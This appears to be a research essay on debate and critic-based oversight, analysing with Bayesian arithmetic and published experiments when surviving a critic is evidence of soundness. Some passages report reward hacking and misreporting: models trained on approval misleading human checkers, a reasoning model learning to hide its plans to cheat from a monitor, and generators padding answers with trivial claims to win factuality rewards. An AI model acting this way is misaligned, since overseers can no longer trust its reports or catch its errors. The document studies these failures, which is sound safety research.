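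Kenton and colleagues limited the length of objections but not of solutions, so their results don't show that shorter arguments are easier to judge correctly. They do show that critics can exploit length too, and that a judge impressed by long objections may reject sound arguments. The limits sometimes left critics too little space to explain a point clearly. An author who has to be brief may likewise leave out the support for a doubtful premise, or spread one long argument over several short papers.

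Alternatively, the judge can require authors to list their steps and say which ones the conclusion needs. This would show whether the theory of motivation depends on all forty theses, but it wouldn't locate a false one. The debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments already had to break their arguments into explicit claims, and the flaws still stayed hidden.

Decomposition is more useful when a computer can check some of the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest. Philosophers could similarly use software to check the logic of an argument. If an argument has ten premises and 190 inferences, and software confirms every inference, people only have to judge the ten premises and whether the formal version means the same as the original.

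In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This reduces careless errors of judgment but doesn't help when most people find a false premise plausible.

All these remedies can reject true conclusions, because some truths have no known short argument. The standard example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. A judge with a 20-step limit would have rejected their proof, and so would one who demanded stability, since a single bad case could have ruined it. Mathematicians later used software to check the whole proof, but nobody can check the premises of a long philosophical argument that way.

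The loss is easier to accept if rejecting an argument doesn't mean declaring its conclusion false. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat an unstable argument as grounds for giving no answer. They note that this is safe but not very useful if it happens for a large share of the questions people care about, and nobody yet knows how large that share is. A judge of philosophical arguments could also return a verdict of "not established". This is milder than counting obscurity as a defeat, and it still gives the generator no credit for an argument that nobody could check.

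The harm is probably smaller in philosophy than in mathematics. A mathematician can be nearly certain of each of a thousand steps, but philosophers are rarely that sure of even one controversial premise, so a long chain of such premises would deserve little confidence even if every critic had failed to refute it. It therefore seems fair to make authors show that their arguments can be checked. The three-hundred-page theory could begin with a list of which of its forty theses are needed to explain the soldier. If only three are needed, a critic can examine them in an afternoon.

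## What it shows that an argument survived a critic

Suppose the three-hundred-page theory of motivation needs only three of its theses to explain the soldier on the grenade, and a critic spends an afternoon examining those three and finds no fault. That gives us some reason to believe the theory. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the critic was to pass the theory if it was bad, and on how many other attempts came before it.

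### What one survival is worth

An argument is sound, as the term is used here, if it has no flaw serious enough to defeat it. For simplicity, this example treats the critic and the judge as a single filter that passes or rejects each argument. Suppose 30 per cent of a generator's arguments are sound, and the filter passes 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, 27 of the 30 sound ones and 14 of the 70 unsound ones survive. So 27 of the 41 survivors, or about 66 per cent, are sound.

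Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after surviving = odds before × (chance of surviving if sound ÷ chance of surviving if unsound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The prior odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 4.5 gives posterior odds of about 1.93, which is a probability of 1.93 ÷ 2.93 ≈ 0.66.

The probability that a surviving argument is sound depends on the generator's starting odds as well as the critic's likelihood ratio, so it can't be worked out from the critic's record alone. On a question so hard that only 1 per cent of the generator's arguments are sound, only about 4 per cent of those that survived the same critic would be sound.

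In this example, rejection is stronger evidence than survival. The critic rejects 3 sound arguments and 56 unsound ones, so a rejected argument has about a 5 per cent chance of being sound. Rejection has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 against soundness, while survival has one of 4.5 to 1 in favour. This depends on the critic rarely rejecting sound arguments. If it passed only half of the sound arguments and a tenth of the unsound ones, survival would count 5 to 1 in favour of soundness and rejection only 1.8 to 1 against. Many of the counterexamples in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment were invalid, so a definition's failure to satisfy those critics was weak evidence against it.

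A second critic helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two critics with these pass rates erred independently, surviving both would multiply the odds that an argument is sound by 4.5 twice, raising the probability to about 90 per cent. Ten such critics would multiply the odds by more than three million. But if the unsound arguments that pass have a kind of flaw the critic never notices, a copy of that critic will pass them too, and nine more rounds may add almost no evidence.

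### Corroboration and severity

Popper would have disliked this calculation. He said a theory is corroborated to the extent that it has stood up to severe tests, and he insisted that corroboration is a report on the theory's past performance, not the probability that it is true. Bold theories are improbable because they rule out a great deal. He even argued that a universal law has zero probability in an infinite universe, in which case no evidence could make the law more probable.

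Still, one of Popper's own measures of severity fits into the calculation. He considered a test more severe the less we should have expected its result without the theory, so he divided the probability of the result if the theory is true by its probability on background knowledge alone. A sound argument survives our critic 90 per cent of the time, and an argument we know nothing about survives 41 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.2. Multiplying the prior probability of 0.3 by 2.2 gives 0.66 again.

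The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo changed the question to what the test would have found. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) she argued that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would very probably have failed if it were false. Anyone can find evidence that agrees with a claim, so agreement means little when the test had no real chance of turning out otherwise. In the sense used here, severity is the probability that the critic would have exposed the argument if it were unsound, which is 80 per cent in the example. The likelihood ratio is therefore

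chance of surviving if sound ÷ (1 − severity)

If sound arguments still survive 90 per cent of the time and the critic defeats 50 per cent of unsound ones (a severity of 50 per cent), a sound argument is only 1.8 times as likely to survive as an unsound one. At a severity of 95 per cent, it is 18 times as likely.

Mayo doesn't then multiply by prior odds, because she doesn't think scientific hypotheses generally have meaningful prior probabilities. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, objected that her account therefore ignores base rates: a claim can pass a severe test and still be very probably false, like the survivors on the hard question. Mayo replied, roughly, that a hypothesis isn't drawn at random from a population, so the proportion of true hypotheses in some collection is little evidence about any one of them. Whatever the merits of that reply in physics, it is weaker here. A judge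 reading the thousandth draft from one generator is sampling from a population, and could estimate the share of sound drafts by checking some carefully.

Severity is also easy to raise without making the test more informative. If the judge tossed a coin to throw out half of the survivors, the share of unsound arguments that pass would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and severity would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. But the share of sound arguments that pass would also halve, from 90 to 45 per cent, so the likelihood ratio would stay at 4.5. Mayo could fairly reply that the coin toss is not part of the test. With an erratic or merely harsh judge, though, it may be hard to tell which rejections come from the test and which are arbitrary. Designers should therefore measure how often a judge rejects good arguments as well as how often it passes bad ones.

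### New arguments and new defences

So far we have assumed that the critic sees only one argument. But a system under strong selection pressure may produce hundreds before it reports one that survived. Whether this weakens the evidence depends on what changes from draft to draft.

If someone asks a generator for arguments about unrelated questions and stops at the first one that survives, that argument has a 66 per cent chance of being sound, whether the critic rejected two arguments before it or two hundred. More rejections mean more work for each survivor, but they don't make it less reliable, because the failure of an argument about punishment is no evidence about an independent argument about knowledge. A thousand drafts would yield about 270 sound survivors and 140 unsound ones.

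Now fix the conclusion. The generator has to defend the claim that everyone always acts from self-interest, and it keeps writing new defences until one gets past the critic. Assume that each defence has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the conclusion is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, and that the drafts succeed or fail independently. If the generator writes n defences, the likelihood ratio for "at least one survived" is

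(1 − 0.1ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Defences written | Chance that one survives if the conclusion is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.30 |

After twenty attempts, at least one defence will almost certainly survive whether or not people are selfish, so its survival barely changes the probability that they are. This is true even though the critic is no worse at judging any single defence. The same problem arises in statistics when researchers test twenty useless treatments at the 5 per cent level and report the one that "worked". The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Mayo's view handles this well because she assesses the severity of the whole procedure, including unreported searches.

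A judge who learns about the failures can recover much of the lost evidence. If the first defence failed and the second survived, the likelihood ratio is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56, which lowers the probability of the conclusion from 0.30 to 0.19. If nine defences out of ten survived, the ratio would exceed 90,000. That figure is not credible because it assumes the defences are independent, and twenty drafts by one language model will share many of their ideas. If all twenty always survived or failed together, they would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio would stay at 4.5. Most real batches will be somewhere in between. Even so, a report that a defence survived is hard to interpret unless it also includes the number of defences the generator wrote.

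If a developer has a log of a thousand drafts and a handful of survivors, most of which argue against universal self-interest, their agreement is informative if the generator was free to argue either side, but not if the instructions fixed the conclusion. The log can look identical in both cases.

### When the generator learns from its survivors

In these examples the critic's pass rates stay the same. Training can change them, because the generator learns to produce whatever got through.

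Suppose one unsound draft in eight has a flaw in the critic's blind spot. These drafts survive 90 per cent of the time, as sound ones do, and the other unsound drafts survive 10 per cent of the time. Overall, 20 per cent of unsound drafts survive, as before. Suppose also that each new batch has the same mix of drafts as the survivors of the previous batch.

| Batch | Sound drafts | Unsound drafts that survive | Likelihood ratio | Survivors that are sound |
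|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 66% | 55% | 1.6 | 76% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 1.08 | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 89% | 1.01 | 77% |

By the fourth batch, unsound drafts survive about as often as sound ones. Once both rates reach 90 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and survival is no evidence of whether a draft is sound. Training did raise the share of sound drafts from 30 to 77 per cent, because the critic weeded out the flaws it could detect, but more training against this critic can't raise it further.

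The final share of sound drafts depends on how common they were at the start compared with unsound drafts in the critic's blind spot. On the hard question, where only 1 per cent of the first drafts were sound, the same process ends with about 7 per cent sound drafts and a survival rate close to 90 per cent, which would make the critic's record look excellent. This matters for philosophy, where a good argument for a bold claim may be much rarer than a bad one that sounds right.

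The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where measures of the money supply had tracked the economy until the authorities began using them to set policy. Likewise, survival is a useful sign that an argument is sound, but it can stop being one when a generator is optimized for it. Chance alone causes a milder version of the problem. If an argument's score is half quality and half luck, the top scorer out of a thousand will usually be good, but not as good as its score, because it was probably lucky too. Training is worse because it can keep producing arguments that score well for the wrong reason.

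AI researchers call this overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings. Then they used a small model's scores to select another model's answers or to train that model. As they optimized further, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection had shifted the answers from the originals and the constants α and β depend on the small model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β. For the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for ten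 answers and only about 2.4 for a thousand. This slow growth is one reason to worry more about training than about picking from many answers.

Those models are now old, and one of them stood in for the humans. Later studies found similar effects with real people and stronger models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval in the usual way, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by roughly 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming tasks. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a second model to read a reasoning model's written reasoning and flag any plan to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalized the flagged plans during training, the reasoning model eventually learned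 to cheat without writing the plan down, and the second model missed most of the cheating.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Kenton and colleagues used a critic that kept learning alongside the model it criticized, and this slowed the decline in accuracy on mathematics problems, so a fixed critic is probably the worst case. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is less encouraging. It describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else, though this is a commentator's impression of one model rather than a measurement.

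No experiment has yet measured how quickly training against a critic leads to philosophical arguments with flaws the critic misses. Several have measured how good critics and judges are before such training, which provides a baseline.

### When a critic improves the verdict

A critic is useful only if it adds something to what a judge could learn from reading the argument alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic does so on programming problems and on visual puzzles that require working out the rule behind a set of grids. A computer can check the answers to both. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second instance of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from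 the proposer.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table gives the change in this score, in percentage points, when the critic took part, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself instead of relying on what the others said.

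| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself: no critic | Judge checked for itself: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
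| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability wasn't enough to make the critic helpful.

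The gain came mostly from catching mistakes. In the successful pairings, the critic cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. In the running example, cutting the survival rate of unsound arguments from 20 to 10 per cent would double the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 9.

But the judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic, so they had in effect adopted its judgments and presumably missed the errors it missed. The critics also endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented faults in right ones, which is the more dangerous mistake when an argument's survival is taken as evidence for it. Drucker and Mahowald's models made the opposite mistake with definitions, producing mainly invalid counterexamples. The instructions may explain the difference, since those models had to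 find a counterexample every time, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference to the verdicts, which were the same after a full debate as after the critic's opening statement 94 to 99 per cent of the time. We should expect this if the critic raises the objections it can find in its opening statement. This is another reason not to count ten rounds with one critic as ten tests.

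Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. On the code problems, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues measured only how well judges labelled answers and didn't train anything on the labels, so they never tested their critics against a generator that had learned to get past them. They sensibly suggest checking beforehand whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of question at hand, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. For philosophical questions, that check needs a trusted set of verdicts, which is harder to get.

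### Agreement with human raters

The ratings collected by Cooper and colleagues come closest to such a set. They let us compare a model's assessment of an objection with a person's, and one person's with another's. Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 of the objections. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 on scales from 0 to 1. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model in the original study, differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. Letting models reason at length before answering didn't reliably help, perhaps because developers had trained that skill mainly on mathematics and code.

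Four to six people also rated about 50 objections separately, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their ratings ended up within 0.3 of each other on all but three of their large disagreements. People who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was true could often agree on how strong the objection was. The hardest disagreements to settle were about what a text meant. For instance, some objections written by language models opened with a correct point and followed it with an example that showed a misunderstanding of it, and raters differed over how much credit this deserved. A filter that gives such objections generous credit will reject arguments it should have passed.

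Models have improved since. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory, with the rated arguments making up 60 per cent of the index. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match them exactly, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. For the rated arguments alone, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, with an estimated ceiling of 0.85. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach that ceiling around the middle of 2027.

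A high correlation over the whole dataset may still overstate how much a judge would help in selecting arguments. Many of the objections are plainly weak, especially those written by models, and a judge can score well by spotting them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* warns that differences in style could reveal which objections are good. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that training a judge on expert ratings mostly improved its ability to recognize low-quality objections, though the improvement persisted after rewriting had changed the style. Strong selection removes drafts with obvious faults early, so the judge then has to tell apart arguments that all seem plausible.

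### Choosing among the survivors

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested almost exactly that, but with proposals for AI safety research instead of philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and at several stages a grader, also Opus 4.6, picked the best of a batch and discarded the rest. Ten safety researchers then scored the 135 that remained. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

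Researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The models scored from about 41 per cent to 60 per cent, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Its score rose when it thought longer, from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest.

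These percentages translate into likelihood ratios. When a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time prefers one proposal to another, the odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. For the human experts the factor is 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3.3. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two proposals isn't the same as passing or failing one, but it suggests that the ratio of 4.5 assumed for the critic in the running example is generous for questions like these.

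Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same prompt. A generator trained against such a judge would presumably learn to echo the question.

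The human standard is shaky too. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons, barely above chance. A sixth of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, and larger shares came from different expectations about experimental results and different views of what matters. Each researcher had about 90 minutes for 15 proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources "to give a considered opinion", which seems fair. The 92 pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times, so the results are less certain than 92 independent pairs would give.

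Part of the models' poor showing may come from the earlier selection. Once a grader has removed every proposal it can recognize as bad, the remaining differences are mostly ones it can't detect, and other models with similar training may miss them too. The same models might do much better on unfiltered proposals. Baig and colleagues didn't test this, but they could easily do so by having the models and the researchers compare some of the discarded proposals with some of the survivors. If the models agreed with the researchers on those comparisons but not on comparisons among the survivors, the grader would have been useful for removing bad proposals but not for choosing among the rest.

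## Whether harder selection leaves arguments saying less

Baig and colleagues' grader rejected the research proposals it could recognize as bad. A critic may also reject arguments for being bold, because a claim that rules out more gives the critic more to attack. If this happens often enough, the arguments that survive twenty objections may be those that rule out almost nothing. To check this, we need a way to measure how much a claim rules out.

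### Counting what a claim rules out

Popper measured a claim's content as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the claim is true, judged before looking at any evidence. His example was a forecast that it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday. The whole forecast has more content than either half and is less likely to come true.

The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, worked out a similar idea for some very simple languages. They imagined a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The census can come out in 4³ = 64 ways. They identified what a claim says with the outcomes it excludes, and they measured the amount in two ways. One is 1 − p. The other is −log₂ p, which is in bits, with one bit for each halving of the possibilities. If all 64 outcomes are equally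 likely, the two measures give these results:

| Claim | Outcomes excluded, of 64 | 1 − p | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 60 | 0.94 | 4 |
| a is a young man | 48 | 0.75 | 2 |
| At least one of the three is male | 8 | 0.125 | 0.19 |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each fits only some of our intuitions. On the second measure, four unrelated facts about the three people add one bit each, as one would expect, but on the first they add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The first measure also gives bold claims similar values close to 1. In the earlier toy world, seven acts were still unexamined and could turn out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. The claim that every act is selfish excluded 127 of these, and the version with an exception for loved ones excluded 124. Their contents are 0.99 and 0.97 on the first measure, but 7 and 5 bits on the second.

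Both measures are hard to apply to philosophy because they need a list of possibilities and a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for human motives. The choice of probabilities also matters, because different choices would give the same claim a different content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that someone who treated every outcome as equally likely, which looks fair, could never learn from experience, because the cases they had seen would not change what they expected of the next one.

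Measuring content by improbability also fails to distinguish between universal claims if, as Popper argued, they all have zero probability in an infinite universe. "Everyone always acts from self-interest" and "everyone always acts from self-interest except on Sundays" would both have a content of 1, or infinitely many bits. The first is still stronger, because it implies the second and the second doesn't imply it. Comparing claims by implication works for most claims that have been narrowed in response to criticism, but it can't rank two unrelated theories.

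Both measures work even less well for necessary truths. "17 × 19 = 323" could not have been false, so it excludes nothing and has zero content, while a contradiction excludes everything and has maximum content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, remarking that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". But many philosophers think that a correct theory of knowledge or of right action could not have been false either. On that view, the correct theory has no content and every incorrect one has as much as possible, so we would have to know which theory was correct before we could measure the content of any of them.

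Carnap and Bar-Hillel assumed an ideal reader who already knows all of logic and mathematics. They allowed that an equation might still be quite informative to an actual person, and this is probably the sense of "informative" we need for philosophical arguments. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach for biographies in *CORE*. They found that a model could get over 80 per cent of its claims verified by repeating trivialities. To prevent this, they had another model estimate how probable each claim was, given platitudes such as that the person exists, and weighted the claim by the negative logarithm of that probability. In a philosophical version, whatever both sides of a dispute accept could replace the platitudes. The estimates would be rough and would depend on who made them.

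### Three kinds of claim and twenty objections

A small model can show how selection might affect content, even without reliable measurements. A generator produces equal numbers of bold claims with 4 bits of content, modest claims with 2 bits, and nearly empty claims with 0.2 bits, roughly like the three claims about the census. A bold claim survives each objection with probability 0.7, a modest one with probability 0.85, and a nearly empty one with probability 0.99.

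Out of 1,000 claims of each kind, about 168 bold, 444 modest and 951 nearly empty ones survive five objections. The average content of the survivors is then

(168 × 4 + 444 × 2 + 951 × 0.2) ÷ (168 + 444 + 951) ≈ 1.12 bits

compared with 2.07 bits at the start. After twenty objections, fewer than one of the 1,000 bold claims is left on average, along with 39 modest and 818 nearly empty ones.

A claim's chances of surviving this critic depend on how much it gives the critic to attack, not on whether it is true. In a modified version, 30 per cent of the bold claims are true, and the critic spares those with probability 0.99 each time. Everything else stays the same.

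| Objections survived | Average content if objections punish exposure (bits) | Average content if true bold claims are hard to defeat (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 1.11 |

With the second critic, about 246 of the 1,000 bold claims survive twenty objections, and nearly all of them are true. Further objections would lower average content only to about 1.08 bits, because true bold claims last as long as nearly empty ones. With the first critic, it would eventually fall to 0.2 bits. Content therefore falls much further when an objection's success depends on how exposed a claim is than when it depends on whether the claim is true.

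The generator's ability matters too. A claim with 4 bits of content, picked at random, has a one in sixteen chance of being true, so a generator that is right 30 per cent of the time is much better than chance. If only one bold claim in sixteen were true, the average content after twenty objections would be 0.49 bits, even with the better critic.

Either a good critic or a bad one can cause a fall in content. If all the bold claims were false, the first critic was right to reject them. But its figures would be the same if 300 of the 1,000 had been true and it had rejected those too, so telling the two cases apart requires checking which claims were true.

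The model also assumes that claims don't change. Some of Liao and colleagues' models rewrote bold claims as nearly empty ones when they answered reviewers. A generator that can do this after the first objection would reach the bottom of the table sooner.

### Why people don't retreat all the way

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem. Someone asked when the French Revolution began can answer 1789, the 1780s or the eighteenth century. The broader answers are safer but less useful. Yaniv and Foster had participants rank estimates by preference in the three studies of *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), and suggested that such judgments involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people make the same trade-off when they report memories, by adjusting how precise their answers are.

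Even people who know very little don't always choose the broadest answer available, as they would if they cared only about accuracy. When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents decide how precise to be, those with little knowledge often gave answers they weren't confident in, because a safe answer would have been too vague to be worth giving. Respondents could avoid both kinds of answer when "don't know" was an option. People seem to think they owe a listener something informative. A generator has no similar incentive unless somebody builds one into its reward.

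Some ways of scoring language models have the opposite effect and encourage bluffing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is unsure of a date will therefore score better on average by guessing "September 30" than by admitting its uncertainty. The paper also notes that a model which always said "I don't know" would make no errors. Similarly, a system that counts only upheld objections doesn't penalize an argument for saying little.

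In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) used vagueness deliberately. Like Carnap and Bar-Hillel, they treated a claim as a way of narrowing down the possibilities. They sampled many of a model's answers to a question, grouped similar ones, and rewrote the model's best answer as a broader claim that covered several of them. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model gave more accurate answers than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. The scoring rule didn't penalize a true answer for being general, so this result is weak evidence of which model had more knowledge.

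### Rewarding models for getting facts right

Several teams have trained models to make fewer factual errors in long answers, such as biographies. Typically, a checker splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence and counts how many claims the evidence supports. This training selects against error in real text, and the results show what else changes when it does.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama with eight billion parameters. In their simplest method, they generated ten answers to each training question and trained the model on the one with the highest share of correct claims. Its accuracy rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent, but the number of correct claims in an average answer fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. This method resembles the survivor model, but it also taught Llama to reason at length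 before answering, so selection may not be the only cause of the drop.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a formula scores them. They first rewarded accuracy alone, then added rewards for detail and relevance. An answer earned the relevance reward if another model preferred it to a reference model's answer. The last column of the table shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

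| What the reward included | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

In this comparison, rewarding accuracy alone didn't make the answers less detailed, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that a pure accuracy reward could make answers much shorter in their experiments. Their formula may have helped keep the answers detailed. It divides the number of correct claims by the total number plus one, to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer whose only claim is correct scores 1/2, while an answer with twenty claims, all correct, scores 20/21.

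The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for detail made this worse, because general facts are easy to get right and each one counted toward it. The relevance reward corrected the problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

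The answer contained little about Leon Wildes, but its facts about immigration law rule out many possibilities, so counting what an answer rules out would miss this failure. A generator defending universal self-interest could likewise fill its argument with well-supported findings about shopping habits. A useful measure of content would count only what bears on the question.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that is closer to surviving objections. An answer scored 0 if the checker found anything in it that contradicted the evidence, and 1 otherwise. This ought to encourage shorter answers, because each added claim is another chance to fail. If each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has about a 60 per cent chance of scoring 1, and one with thirty has about a 21 per cent chance.

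The average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. A judge preferred the model's answers to general requests over a standard set of answers about as often as before, 53.9 per cent of the time compared with 54.7. After training with a score that counted supported claims one by one, this preference rate fell to 42.2 per cent, and the model tended to produce broad, trivially true statements.

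An all-or-nothing reward alone doesn't seem enough to keep answers informative. Chen, Asai and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which included giving detailed answers. When they weakened this penalty, the model earned the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. They also stopped training early if the model's performance on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10 per cent.

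Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, had less success with the same two kinds of reward. Their score combines accuracy with the number of correct claims, so an answer with two claims, both correct, scores only 0.18 out of 1 if a good answer would contain twenty. Averaged over five tests and multiplied by 100, the scores of two smaller Qwen models changed by less than one point under either reward, while a Llama model's score rose from 61.5 to about 68 under both. Either the Qwen models' answers hardly changed, or gains in accuracy roughly cancelled out losses of detail. Training models to decline when they were likely to be wrong sharply lowered scores, in one case from 65.6 to 30.2.

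Their own method did better. They trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then to write an answer mainly from the reliable steps. This raised the same model's combined score from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6.

Other researchers have built similar safeguards into their rewards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty based on the relevance and density of the information in an answer, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an added reward for general quality.

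### A critic that made answers more informative

The best evidence against a general loss of content comes from *RLAC* (2025), in which a generator model writes a biography and a critic flags one claim in it as false. An external checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the generator does. The main version trains both, so the critic keeps adapting to the generator's mistakes. *RLAC* also tests a version with a fixed critic and one in which random verdicts replace the checker's.

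| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training against the fixed critic produced a higher share of correct facts, but partly because the generator said less. The fixed critic had also largely stopped finding errors. Before long, about 81 per cent of the facts it picked out were correct, compared with only about 60 per cent after sixteen rounds for the critic that kept learning. The generator trained against the learning critic gave two more correct facts per biography than it had before training, and far fewer wrong ones. A larger model also improved, from 22.5 correct facts to 24.3.

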